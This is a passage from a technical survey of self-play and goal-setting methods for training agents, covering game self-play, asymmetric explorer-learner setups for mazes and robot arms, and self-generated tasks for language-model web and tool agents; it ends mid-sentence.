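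Playing against all past versions fixes this. After one version that plays rock and one that plays paper, rock would score −1/2 on average against the two, scissors 0 and paper +1/2, so the program plays paper for another round. Against one rock and two papers, scissors and paper both average 1/3, so the program can switch to scissors. Over time, the shares of the three moves in the whole history approach a third each. The latest version still plays a single move and is easy to beat, so the mixture of all versions is the strategy to keep.

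AlphaGo Zero trained on positions from its most recent 500,000 games, or twenty batches, so it kept learning from games by earlier versions. A new version also had to win more than 55% of its games against the current best before it could generate training data. Silver and colleagues report smooth progress without the oscillations that earlier research had suggested. The 55% test can't be the whole explanation, because in rock-paper-scissors each new version could easily beat the last while the strategies went in circles. AlphaZero also dropped the test and still did well. Go and chess probably leave less room for cycles because a player that beats a strong opponent usually beats weaker ones too.

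### Hide-and-seek

Competition can also produce skills that nobody planned. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI put two teams in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see any of them and a penalty otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned a reward for using the objects.

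The hiders learned to run away, and later to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to push ramps against the walls and climb over, so the hiders started locking the ramps in place before the search began. Much later, the seekers learned to ride a box across the floor, because the simulator let an agent move a box while standing on it. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes as well.

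Each new skill one team learned gave the other team a new problem, so the tasks kept changing even though the physics stayed the same, and nobody had to decide which skill came next. But fixed physics and a small set of objects limit how far this can go. Baker and colleagues observed six stages over hundreds of millions of games, and the last two depended on a quirk of the simulator.

### Explorer and learner by the same standards

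Like a board game, the shop has fixed rules, since a program determines what each click does and neither copy of the model can change it. But while the rules of Go define what counts as winning, the EXIF learner trains on whatever goal the explorer writes in its own words.

The labels are also less reliable. The shop's scoring program can score purchases for the benchmark's requests but not for requests the explorer makes up, so the learner imitates those purchases without any check that they are correct. A fair share of the examples were invalid, so a longer loop would have more opportunity to go wrong than one in which the rules determine every label.

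The learner also has no evenly matched opponent. A Go program gets harder problems as its copy improves, while the explorer changes only through the advice in its prompt. The early plateau without that advice is roughly what one might expect from practice against a fixed opponent. Other methods reward a proposer for tasks that the learner solves about half the time, as a substitute for the even match that a Go program gets automatically.

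EXIF also has no equilibrium to approach, because the explorer receives no reward, and a setup that rewards only one player isn't really a game.

### Is it real self-play?

In *Position*, a set of slides, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection under the heading "Not Real Self-Play". They point out that training with a proposer and a learner is not zero-sum and has no Nash equilibrium, and they consider it closer to autonomous curriculum learning. Curriculum learning gives a model tasks in an order that suits its current ability. If the objection is right, AlphaZero's success is weak evidence of what such a loop can achieve.

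Finite games that are not zero-sum also have Nash equilibria, but these don't come with the same guarantee as equilibria in zero-sum games. Suppose a proposer gets the highest reward for tasks that the learner solves half the time, and it asks the learner to guess coin flips. The learner can't do better than half and the proposer can't get a higher reward, so they are in equilibrium even though neither is learning anything.

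Zero-sum payoffs would be worse because they would reward the proposer for setting impossible tasks. Departing from zero-sum play is a sensible way to avoid this problem, and it doesn't seem to be a reason to disqualify the method.

Calling proposer-learner training a curriculum doesn't settle whether it is self-play. *SPIRAL* describes ordinary competitive self-play as an automatic curriculum, because an improving copy is an increasingly hard opponent. On this view, training counts as self-play if the model's own progress changes the tasks it gets. A proposer that trains alongside the learner meets this standard, while EXIF meets it only partly, through the advice. This seems the best argument for using the name, but it doesn't support the inference from AlphaZero. The minimax guarantee doesn't carry over, so whether a proposer and learner keep improving is a separate empirical question.

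*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* offers some early evidence from a small-scale repeat of the Python-based self-play in *Absolute Zero*. Liu, Qi and colleagues estimated how much reusable structure a model could learn from each round's data by measuring how far its prediction error fell as it trained on that data. The amount fluctuated sharply and did not grow steadily, while the learner got worse and the proposer's tasks became repetitive. The researchers don't think a curriculum is enough, because tasks can get harder while repeating the same structure. Their measure is new and, as they acknowledge, not yet widely validated. It also doesn't track whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

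### Language models that play games

*SPIRAL* avoids the objection by having language models play actual zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation. One model plays both sides under different prompts, and the reward of 1, 0 or −1 comes only at the end of the game.

Because the two sides have opposite rewards, updates to the shared weights can be unstable, and one side may have an advantage from the start. *SPIRAL* therefore keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the reward for each game $G$ and side $p$, and subtracts it:

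$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\, R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

If the first player in noughts and crosses has averaged 0.4, that average is subtracted from each result, so a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%.

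Training took 400 steps of 128 samples each. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, none of which involve the games. The middle column is for models that imitated 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
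| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on such simple games does help with mathematics, but the large gains are all on base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. The other two models gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of the base models' improvement may therefore come from learning to reason at length and give a proper answer, which other kinds of training also teach.

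*SPIRAL* argues that specific reasoning habits carry over from games to mathematics. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions from late in training. It found expected-value calculations in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures are suggestive, but working through cases is so common in mathematics that the similar rates for that habit could be partly a coincidence.

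In *SPIRAL*, training against random opponents did not help, and training against a fixed Gemini model gave smaller gains than self-play. The model trained against Gemini raised its win rate against that opponent from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model won between 50% and 53% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. *SPIRAL* takes this as a sign that the first model was exploiting a fixed opponent and the second was still learning. The win rates alone can't show that, because a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against its earlier self, so the benchmark scores are better evidence.

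### Turning instructions into a game

*SPIRAL* still needs games that somebody designed. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried to make a game out of following instructions. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plays both roles. Under a special prompt it acts as the proposer and writes a query $q$, and without that prompt it acts as the learner and writes an answer $a$. A reward model gives the answer a score $R(q,a)$, which the learner tries to raise and the proposer tries to lower:

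$$\min_{\pi_{\text{proposer}}} \max_{\pi_{\text{learner}}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[R(q,a)]$$

The learner writes several answers to each query and, much as in GRPO, learns from how each answer's score compares with the group's average. The proposer's reward is the negative of that average. The training also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original version, partly to keep the proposer from writing meaningless text that nobody could answer well.

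In some of Kuba and colleagues' experiments, play degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the learner answered most queries in Python, whether or not code was useful, because the reward model gave such answers high scores. To prevent this, they had the original model rate each exchange on a seven-point scale, with points for a clear query and a helpful answer, and added the rating to both players' rewards. Both players now gain reward from sensible exchanges, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

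*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* compares the trained models with the original model on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chatbots, using GPT-4o as the judge. Because of ties, the original model wins only about a third of its comparisons with itself. The zero-sum version won 40.1% and the version with quality ratings 40.6%, close to the 40.9% from ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions. When training continued from the reinforcement-learning model, the version with ratings raised its win rate to 43.1%, while the zero-sum version lowered it to 40.0%. The gains were largest on open-ended conversation, and performance on some other kinds of query got worse. The abstract of a later version of the paper also reports gains in mathematics and coding.

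The published queries still drift towards impossible tasks. After 500 rounds, the proposer's query is about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it is for a submarine that can dive to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, it is for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The learner's answer about the submarine is well organised and includes a warning that the project may be impossible, but it gives the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, instead of about 11 times. The training needs a reward model, though no written instructions, and Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that where no exact check exists, the quality of that model's judgement limits how good the learner can become.

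## Setting goals for a copy in mazes and robot arms

In an older kind of self-play, the proposer carries out each task before a copy attempts it. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) introduced this method in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, using small neural networks that learned to move through mazes and play simple games. They called the proposer Alice and the learner Bob, names that EXIF reuses. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* traces today's proposer-and-learner training of language models back to this work.

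### Repeating or undoing what the explorer did

The explorer starts in a state $s_0$, acts, and then chooses a stop action in a state $s_t$. If a program can reset the environment, the learner starts again from $s_0$ and has to reach $s_t$. If the actions are reversible, the learner can instead start from $s_t$ and try to return to $s_0$. In a maze with a light switch and a door, for example, the explorer might turn on the light and open the door. The learner then has to do the same after a reset, or turn the light off and close the door if it starts from $s_t$.

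Only the repeating version guarantees a feasible task, because the explorer's own actions solve it. Undoing those actions can be much harder or much easier than doing them. In one experiment, a car in a valley must build up momentum to escape. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeating version there, since rolling back down takes no skill.

Both agents earn rewards based on time:

$$R_B = -\gamma t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

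Here $t_A$ is the number of steps the explorer takes before it stops, $t_B$ is the number the learner needs, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the rewards. The learner does best by being quick, and the explorer does best when the learner is much slower than it was. If the learner runs out of time, $t_B$ is whatever remained of the episode, $t_{\text{Max}} - t_A$. For a task that the learner fails, the explorer therefore earns

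$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_{\text{Max}} - 2t_A)$$

Each extra step counts against the explorer twice, because it adds to the explorer's own time and leaves less time for the learner to use up. In the maze experiments, $t_{\text{Max}}$ was 80 and $\gamma$ was 0.1. The table uses these settings with invented step counts.

| Task | Explorer's steps | Learner's steps | Explorer's reward | Learner's reward |
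|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light (learner can do it) | 10 | 12 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Open the door (learner fails) | 15 | 65 | 5.0 | −6.5 |
| Turn on the light, open the door and walk through (learner fails) | 30 | 50 | 2.0 | −5.0 |
| A long tour of the maze (learner fails) | 40 | 40 | 0 | −4.0 |

Opening the door gives the explorer the most reward because it is the quickest task that the learner can't yet do. Once the learner can open the door in 17 steps, that task gives a reward of only 0.2, and the explorer gets more from setting the longer task. The tasks get harder as the learner improves, even though nobody has defined what "harder" means.

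Whenever the learner is slower than the explorer, their rewards add up to $-\gamma t_A$, so the game is not zero-sum. It still has a useful equilibrium, because when neither agent can do better by changing alone, the learner must know the quickest route between any two states. The explorer must be earning nothing at that point, since a positive reward would mean that the learner is slower on some task and could improve by taking the quickest route. If the learner were slow between any other pair of states, the explorer could earn a reward by taking the quickest route between them and setting that as the task.

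This argument assumes a finite, predictable environment, starting points that cover all of it, and agents that store a separate choice for every situation. It also assumes that the agents can find any improvement that exists. Real training makes small changes to what an agent already does, so an explorer that never tries a task gets no sign that the task would earn a reward. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee anything with neural networks.

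### Less practice on the real task

Sukhbaatar and colleagues alternated self-play with episodes of a target task that had its own reward, and measured how quickly the learner mastered that task. In the maze, the learner started in the dark and had to reach a flag behind the closed door. It learned to do this much sooner with self-play than without. In one run, the explorer at first touched no objects, then one, and later two or three. An explorer that acted at random never used more than one.

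In a hallway of 25 positions, a random explorer helped the learner at first but later held it back, because it never set long journeys. A trained explorer did about as well as a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Self-play also matched two leading exploration techniques on the car in the valley, where ordinary training failed completely. With self-play, a simulated swimming worm earned rewards earlier than with those techniques but ended at a similar level. In the strategy game StarCraft, where the goal was to build as many soldiers as possible in 200 steps, the learner improved faster and finished with a better result with self-play than with the exploration bonus.

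Except in the hallway experiment, these comparisons count only target episodes and leave out self-play. In one version of the swimming experiment, self-play took up three quarters of all steps. The results are good evidence that self-play can replace some of the practice that uses an external reward, but they don't show that the learner needs less practice overall.

The benefit also depends on whether the explorer's tasks resemble the target task. In the maze, the target episodes always started with the light off. When most self-play episodes started with the light on, the repeating version did poorly, but the undoing version worked well because the explorer would turn the light off and the learner had to turn it back on. The explorer's reward depends only on difficulty, so it contains no information about which skills people will want. EXIF gets some of that information from its prompts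 and, in the shop, from the validation tasks.

### How an explorer gets stuck

An explorer that maximises its average reward is not rewarded for setting varied tasks. In the swimming experiment, it came to favour one direction, so it mostly taught the learner to swim that way.

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, found a more serious problem when they tested the method in their own maze. The explorer proposed starting positions from which the learner had to reach a fixed goal. The learner improved faster than it did when practising from random positions, but it never reached the goal from more than 40% of starting positions. They found that the learner sometimes improved faster than the explorer and then finished every task more quickly than the explorer had. The explorer therefore earned zero reward whatever it did, so it had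 nothing to learn from.

One experiment reproduced the problem with an artificial learner that could return from any point inside a circle. After ten rounds, the explorer had learned to stop just outside the circle. Enlarging the circle then reduced the explorer's reward to zero, but the explorer kept going to the same place.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues answered a similar criticism by saying that it relied on a sudden jump in the learner's ability, which they thought unlikely in practice. The problem seems real, because the maze run got stuck without an artificial jump. But the explorer in that maze was also limited by drawing its movements from a single bell curve, which tends to settle on one direction. Sukhbaatar and colleagues let their explorer choose from a list of separate actions.

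One remedy they suggest is to train several explorers and push them to behave differently. The invented shoppers in EXIF look like a simpler version of this, since a new persona in the prompt may be enough to make the same language model explore a different part of the shop.

### A game for two robot arms

Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, applied the idea at OpenAI to a simulated robot arm that rearranges objects on a table. Their learner trained only on the explorer's goals, then faced human-designed tasks it had never practised. The learner has to start from exactly the same arrangement of objects as the explorer, which is easy to restore in a simulator but hard on a real table.

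In the version with one or two blocks, the explorer moves the arm for 100 steps, and the final arrangement becomes the goal. The learner has up to 200 steps per block to bring each one within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its goal. It earns a point for each block in place, loses the point if it knocks the block away, and earns five more when every block is in place. The explorer sets up to five goals per game. If the learner fails at one, it does not attempt the rest, which also count as failures.

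The explorer earns 1 point for a valid goal, meaning it has moved something and nothing has fallen off the table. It earns 5 more if the learner fails, and loses 3 if an object ends up outside the area that the arm can reach and the camera can see. A valid goal inside that area is therefore worth 6 points if the learner fails and 1 if it succeeds. Over a game, the explorer can earn 30 points if the learner fails on the first goal, but only 5 if the learner solves five goals.

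These rewards have no time term, so the explorer has no incentive to prefer the simplest task the learner can't do. Plappert and colleagues also tried the older time-based reward in their setup and got very similar results. The explorer starts out unskilled and has to reach every goal itself within 100 steps, which is probably enough to keep the early goals easy.

### Copying the explorer's solution

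The explorer's trajectory ends at the goal, so it also demonstrates how to get there. Plappert and colleagues label the trajectory with its final state as the goal and train the learner to imitate the actions. They call this Alice behavioural cloning (ABC), and it refines a technique from a 2018 paper by Sukhbaatar and others. The learner imitates the explorer only after failing to reach the goal itself, because the explorer may have got there by accident, and a learner that can already reach the goal has little to gain from copying an inefficient route.

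The full loss is $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ABC}}$, where the first part is ordinary reinforcement learning and the second is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ABC}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{clip}\left(\frac{\pi_B(a_t \mid s_t, g;\, \theta)}{\pi_B(a_t \mid s_t, g;\, \theta_{\text{old}})},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\right)\right]$$

The fraction is the learner's current probability of taking the copied action, divided by its probability when the game took place. Training rewards raising this fraction, but only up to 1.2. For example, if an action had a probability of 10%, training stops rewarding increases once it reaches 12%, until the next batch of games. Without this limit, imitation sometimes changed the learner too abruptly.

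The tests with blocks covered pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking. The full method learned all four. Without ABC, the learner failed at every one of them. The other ablations did less damage:

- Without the limit on imitation, the learner was slightly slower at lifting and stacking, and training was less stable.
- When the learner also imitated goals it had already solved, flipping became noticeably unstable.
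- With one goal per game instead of five, learning was much slower and less stable.

Plappert and colleagues also trained learners directly on the four test tasks, without an explorer, but these learners made no progress. A hand-designed schedule that gradually moved the goals further away taught the learner only to push and flip a single block. Even a schedule that combined all their ideas didn't teach it to lift or stack.

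This comparison was meant to measure the effect of the curriculum that self-play produces, but the learners without an explorer also had no demonstrations to copy. Self-play without demonstrations failed too, and did worse than the schedule that taught pushing and flipping. The advantage may therefore come largely from the demonstrations, or from combining them with the curriculum. A fairer test would have added demonstrations to the hand-designed schedules, but someone would have had to record them, and avoiding that work is one of the main attractions of self-play.

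With two blocks, later explorers set goals that the learner solved less often, while the learner kept improving against earlier explorers. So this explorer did not get stuck in the way Florensa and colleagues describe. It also found goals that nobody had planned, such as lifting several blocks at once or building a tower and steadying it with the arm. The learner eventually learned these skills with the help of ABC.

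A larger version had up to ten objects of many shapes and used camera images. It took 256 graphics processors per agent and more than 16,000 ordinary processors to run the simulations. The tests included laying a table, setting out chess pieces and standing dominoes in a curve, all with objects that had not appeared in training. Plappert and colleagues call the results "decent" for many tasks. The learner had trouble with rolling balls, with fitting arches together into a rainbow and with stacking more than three blocks.

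### What EXIF kept and what it changed

| | Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Plappert and colleagues | Yang and colleagues (EXIF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directs the explorer | Reward for the learner's extra time | Reward for the learner's failure | Written advice about the learner's weaknesses |
| Form of a goal | A state to reach or restore | Positions and angles of objects | A sentence |
| How the learner trains | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, plus imitation after failures | Imitation only |
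| Does the explorer train? | Yes | Yes | No |

EXIF keeps the main advantage of acting first, which is that each task is feasible and comes with a demonstration. The two agents can have different weights. In the earlier experiments, they had the same kind of network but separate weights, and Plappert and colleagues base their guarantee of feasibility on both agents using the same robot. Similarly, GPT-4o can demonstrate a purchase to Qwen because both can click the same buttons. *Self-Questioning Language Models* takes its two roles from the robot-arm work, but its proposer writes questions without answering them first, so it loses both the guarantee and the demonstration.

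Turning the outcome into a sentence weakens the guarantee, because EXIF's explorer can misdescribe what it did. The robot's goal is the final arrangement itself, which needs no description. But a sentence can leave out details that don't matter, such as which pages the agent visited to find a customer an adapter for less than 15 dollars. When the goal is a state, a person has to decide in advance which details count. In StarCraft, for example, matching the explorer's state exactly was almost impossible, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues required only that the learner have at least as many units and minerals as the explorer.

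Written advice works faster than a reward. An explorer trained on rewards needs many games to discover what the learner finds difficult, while a language model can read the advice and follow it on its next trip. But a reward depends directly on how the learner performs on the explorer's tasks, so an explorer that chooses bad tasks soon stops earning rewards for them. Bad advice isn't corrected automatically, and it stays in the prompt for a whole round.

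EXIF's learner trains only by imitation, which the robot arm also needed. Plappert and colleagues did not test a learner that only imitates, so their results don't show how much EXIF loses by leaving out reinforcement learning. EXIF does lose a record of which tasks the learner could already do, because the learner never attempts the explorer's tasks during training. The learner therefore imitates all of them.

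### Newer robots and an opponent on the pitch

An explorer that acts first can only set goals that it can reach itself. Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022) argue in *It Takes Four to Tango* that this wastes many episodes early in training, when the unskilled explorer sets simple, repetitive goals. Their method has two learners, A and B, and two networks that set goals without acting. One network receives a reward of $R^A - R^B$, the difference between the learners' returns on its goal, and the other receives $R^B - R^A$ on its own goal. If both learners fail equally at an impossible goal, the reward is zero, so the networks have little incentive to set such goals, although the method doesn't prove that a goal is feasible before setting it. In simulated tasks such as walking and tossing a ball, the method generalised better to unfamiliar goals than OpenAI's did.

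The method would not work with two truly identical learners, because they would have the same average return on every goal and the networks would have nothing to learn from. Du and colleagues observe a milder form of this problem at the start of training, when both learners are about equally unskilled.

Self-driving research has kept the requirement that the teacher demonstrate a solution to the problems it sets. In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Zhang, Biswas and colleagues train a teacher to steer some of the cars in simulated traffic so that the student's cars crash. The teacher then has to take over the student's cars and avoid the crash. It could make this easier by driving the other cars more gently, so the simulator replays their original manoeuvres. The teacher also earns a reward for staying close to recorded human driving. The student had significantly fewer collisions,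 both in ordinary traffic and in hand-designed dangerous scenarios.

*RoboACE* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses one language-model agent to choose practice tasks for simulated robot arms and another to attempt them with the help of a pretrained robot controller. Other agents revise the prompts, code and tools on each side in turn, leaving all the models' weights unchanged. On LIBERO, the benchmark that supplied the practice tasks, the success rate rose from 63.5% to 99.0%, but this was only 2.1 points above the controller alone, which reached 96.9%. Results on a much harder variant are better evidence of new ability: the controller managed 11.5%, the original system 19.5% and the revised one 30.5%. All these results come from a single development run. New tasks have to pass checks for physical validity and reachability, but nobody has to complete one before the robot practises it.

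The most publicised recent result comes from competitive self-play rather than goal setting. In *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the robotics company Skild AI reports that its S1 model learned soccer by playing recent versions of itself in a simulator for the equivalent of 140 years, with scoring as the only objective. The company says the model learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall, and then played on a real humanoid robot. Skild AI argues that a model trained on human data can't exceed human ability and that self-play can remove this limit, but it acknowledges that robot soccer in general remains far below human level.

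Before self-play, the model practised dribbling and kicking in drills that had their own rewards and human examples to follow, according to Humanoids Daily in *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years of Simulated Self-Play* (2026). Skild AI has not yet published its detailed methods or how much computing power the training used. Google DeepMind had already transferred one-on-one soccer from simulation to miniature humanoids in work published in 2024, so the newer part is applying self-play to a general robot model. Skild AI says it is extending the approach to everyday tasks, but many of these have no opponent or score, so someone or something will still have to set the goals.

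## Explorers that are themselves trained

A language model can easily write a task that sounds reasonable but can't be done, such as returning an order that doesn't exist. A grounded task avoids this problem because the proposer has already reached the task's outcome in the environment. If a sequence of actions led from a starting state $s_0$ to a state $s^*$, a learner that starts from $s_0$ can also reach $s^*$, as long as the environment responds the same way each time.

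As in EXIF, a feasible task can still have a poor description, and a verifier can accept the wrong result. Most systems that deal with these problems keep the proposer frozen, as EXIF does, but *Explorer-Zero* trains it.

### Choosing the goal afterwards

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and others introduced in 2017, relabels a failed attempt with a goal that the attempt did achieve. If an agent aims for goal $g$ and ends up in state $s'$, training treats the attempt as though $s'$ had been the goal. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) explains that an agent that rarely reaches $g$ would otherwise get very little reward to learn from. For example, if an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household, can't put a spoon in a cabinet and puts it in a drawer instead, the attempt can serve as a demonstration of how to put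 a spoon in a drawer.

The original method uses states as goals, so relabelling only means copying the state that the agent reached. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *BAGEL*, extended the idea to instructions in words. One prompted model, PaLM 2, plays every role. It acts without an instruction, reads its trajectory $\tau$ and writes an instruction $g$ that fits. The first instruction is often a poor description, so the model tries to follow it, which produces a new trajectory, and then labels that one:

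$$g^{k} \sim p_{\text{label}}(\cdot \mid \tau^{k}), \qquad \tau^{k+1} \sim \pi_{\text{agent}}(\cdot \mid g^{k})$$

The method repeats this round trip up to five times, until a filter (the same model again) judges that the instruction and the trajectory match. Murty and colleagues put the resulting examples into the model's prompt rather than training the model on them. On ten difficult web tasks, the average score rose from 46.8 to 53.0 with one round of labelling, and to 61.0 with repeated round trips. When the process started from a written instruction, the corresponding scores were 52.0 and 56.0. Round trips help there too, because an agent that fails at an impossible instruction still produces a trajectory that the labeller can describe.

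*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used the labeller to guide exploration as well. Every four actions, a model tries to describe the trajectory so far as a sub-task. If the description doesn't fit, the program abandons the episode, on the theory that a sensible long task consists of sensible shorter ones.

*NNetNav* also includes a stricter test that EXIF lacked, comparing equal numbers of proposal-first and exploration-first examples that went through the same filter. Llama-3.1-8B completed 1.0% of the tasks on WebArena (a set of self-hosted websites) before training, 4.2% after training on proposal-first data and 7.2% after training on exploration-first data. On a set of small web interfaces, proposal-first data didn't help, while exploration-first data raised the average reward from 0.28 to 0.48. So acting first has some benefit beyond producing fewer failed attempts. One likely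 reason is that a model that has seen only a site's front page can't propose tasks that involve anything deeper in the site.

The same Llama model also produced its own training data, with 200 episodes on each of five websites yielding 302 examples. Training on these raised its success rate from 1.0% to 5.3%. The improvement came from the shop and the map site, while the other three sites stayed at zero. This fits the EXIF result with two copies of Qwen, where the weaker explorer seemed to do best in the environment it could already handle.

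### Proposing without exploring

*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses no grounded tasks. A frozen model proposes tasks from whatever context is available. For a famous site such as Amazon, the name is enough, because the model already has information about what people do there. For less familiar sites, it gets screenshots from people's recorded visits. The agent attempts the tasks, and another frozen model judges success from the final three screenshots and the agent's answer. The agent is then trained to imitate the attempts that pass.

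The argument for this approach is that current models are better at proposing and judging web tasks than at carrying them out. Impossible tasks waste compute, but training ignores failed attempts, so these tasks teach the agent something wrong only if the judge mistakes a failure for a success. The best agent completed 33.0% of its test tasks, compared with 22.6% for the strongest other open model. Proposing tasks from context clearly can work, at least on websites the proposer knows well.

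### Tasks that come with their own tests

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), the proposer tries out the tools and then writes an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution and three failure cases. In a simulated shop's customer-service system, the instruction might be to exchange a water bottle for a glass one. The checking program looks up the order and confirms that it lists the right exchange. The example solution calls the exchange tool with the right item, and a failure case calls it with the wrong one. The task enters the training set only if the code runs, the example solution passes the check and every failure case fails it.

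When Llama-3.1-8B proposed the tasks, 47.7% had a checking program that ran, 9.5% also had a solution that passed, and only 5.2% met all the conditions. At that rate, generating 800 usable tasks takes about 15,000 attempts.

Requiring a working solution removes many impossible tasks, but it also favours checking programs that accept almost anything, since any solution passes those. Zhou and colleagues inspected 50 attempts for each version of the method and found that the solution requirement increased false successes, while adding failure cases eliminated them from the sample. Many attempts still failed through no fault of the agent, mostly because the instruction was incomplete. For example, an instruction asks the agent to return "one of my latest orders" when the checking program expects a particular order.

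The same Llama model then attempted 800 of these tasks and trained on its successful attempts. The table shows its success rates on human-written tests alongside those of a version of Proposer-Agent-Evaluator that used the same model as proposer and judge.

| Environment | Untrained | Proposer-Agent-Evaluator | Self-Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation with tools | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
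| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Shop customer service | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline customer service | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average nearly doubled, though web browsing accounts for more than half of the gain. Proposing from context helped only in the calculation environment, where the tools' documentation contains almost everything the proposer needs.

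This comparison changes both the tasks and the verifier. A second experiment helps to separate their effects. Llama-3.1-8B imitated all of a larger model's attempts at the proposed tasks, without using the verifier to filter out failures. The gap was then much smaller, with averages of 32.2% for Self-Challenging and 30.1% for Proposer-Agent-Evaluator. Most of the advantage in the table therefore seems to come from knowing which attempts succeeded. The feasibility of the tasks may matter less on its own, much as EXIF's more valid data gave only a modest improvement.

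The skills were also narrow. One model trained on data from all four environments did no better than separate models trained for each, and Zhou and colleagues found that the agents had mostly learned details of particular tools. In the calculation environment, an agent trained on 800 tasks made with the help of hand-written examples still did better than one trained on 800 self-generated tasks.

### Reached states as goals

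*State2State* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes the sentence altogether. A program takes random valid actions in a text environment and records the observations. It replays each trajectory three times and keeps only observations that appear every time. The learner then starts from the same initial state and has to make the environment print exactly the same text, such as "You heat the potato 1 using the microwave 1", which the verifier checks by comparing two strings.

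No model can misdescribe such a task or write a faulty check for it. But many targets are things nobody would want, such as dipping one flower pot in another to transfer water, and the learner gets no practice at interpreting requests. The results on human-written tasks were accordingly mixed. Qwen3-4B rose from 33.5% to 44.9% in ALFWorld and fell from 23.6% to 21.0% in ScienceWorld, while the 8B model gained about two points in each. The method worked better as preparation for reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. With it, the 4B model reached 92.0% in ALFWorld and 55.5% in ScienceWorld, compared with 86.1% and 49.6% without it. The prepared models had more training in total, so these gains don't show that the method saves computing.

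Lei and colleagues also tried a strong language model as the explorer, but random actions gave better results in ScienceWorld, 55.5% against 52.6%. They attribute the difference to the language model seeing less of the environment, because it kept to activities that people would set as tasks.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, found that agents trained to complete tasks tended to stop early or return to the same few places when free to explore. Extending EXIF by copying the learner's improved weights into the explorer could therefore produce a worse explorer. Ye and colleagues instead rewarded exploration directly, by the share of a predefined list of places, objects and possible actions that the agent discovered. This improved both exploration and later performance on tasks, but it depends on having such a list.

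### How Explorer-Zero makes a task

Liu, Belli and colleagues train the explorer using the learner's results. Both start from the same Qwen3 model and take turns training over four rounds. In each round, the explorer trains for 15 or 25 steps, then the learner trains for 25 or 50.

The proposer can take the environment's normal actions and make three extra calls. `declare` ends exploration and names a candidate task. `subtask` records a step the proposer has just completed and saves the environment's state. `finish` gives the final wording of the task and saves the final state.

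In one published example from AppWorld, the proposer looks through a simulated music account and finds that 16 of the 18 songs in the library are not in any playlist. It declares the task of creating a playlist called "Missing in Action" with every song that is not already in one. It creates the playlist and records that as a subtask. Its first attempt to add the songs fails because it guessed the command's name, so it reads the documentation and tries again. It records the second subtask, checks that the playlist contains the right songs, and calls `finish`. A model that had not looked at the account could have written the same task description, but it would not have known whether any songs qualified or what the finished playlist should contain.

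The learner starts from the same state $s_0$ and sees only the description. A program decides whether the learner succeeded by comparing two sets of changes from $s_0$, those in the learner's final state and those in the proposer's. The learner can complete subtasks in any order, and they count even if it later undoes them. When a subtask only involves looking something up, the learner has to make the same request as the proposer and get the same value.

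This replaces the model-written checking program with a record of what happened, but the description still has to match the record. If the proposer asked for "a relaxing playlist" and saved one with four particular songs, a learner that chose four other relaxing songs would fail. A filter rejects tasks that name an app or object missing from the proposer's trajectory, but it has no rule for descriptions that leave out something the saved state contains.

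### Rewards for both roles

An invalid proposal earns nothing. A valid one earns

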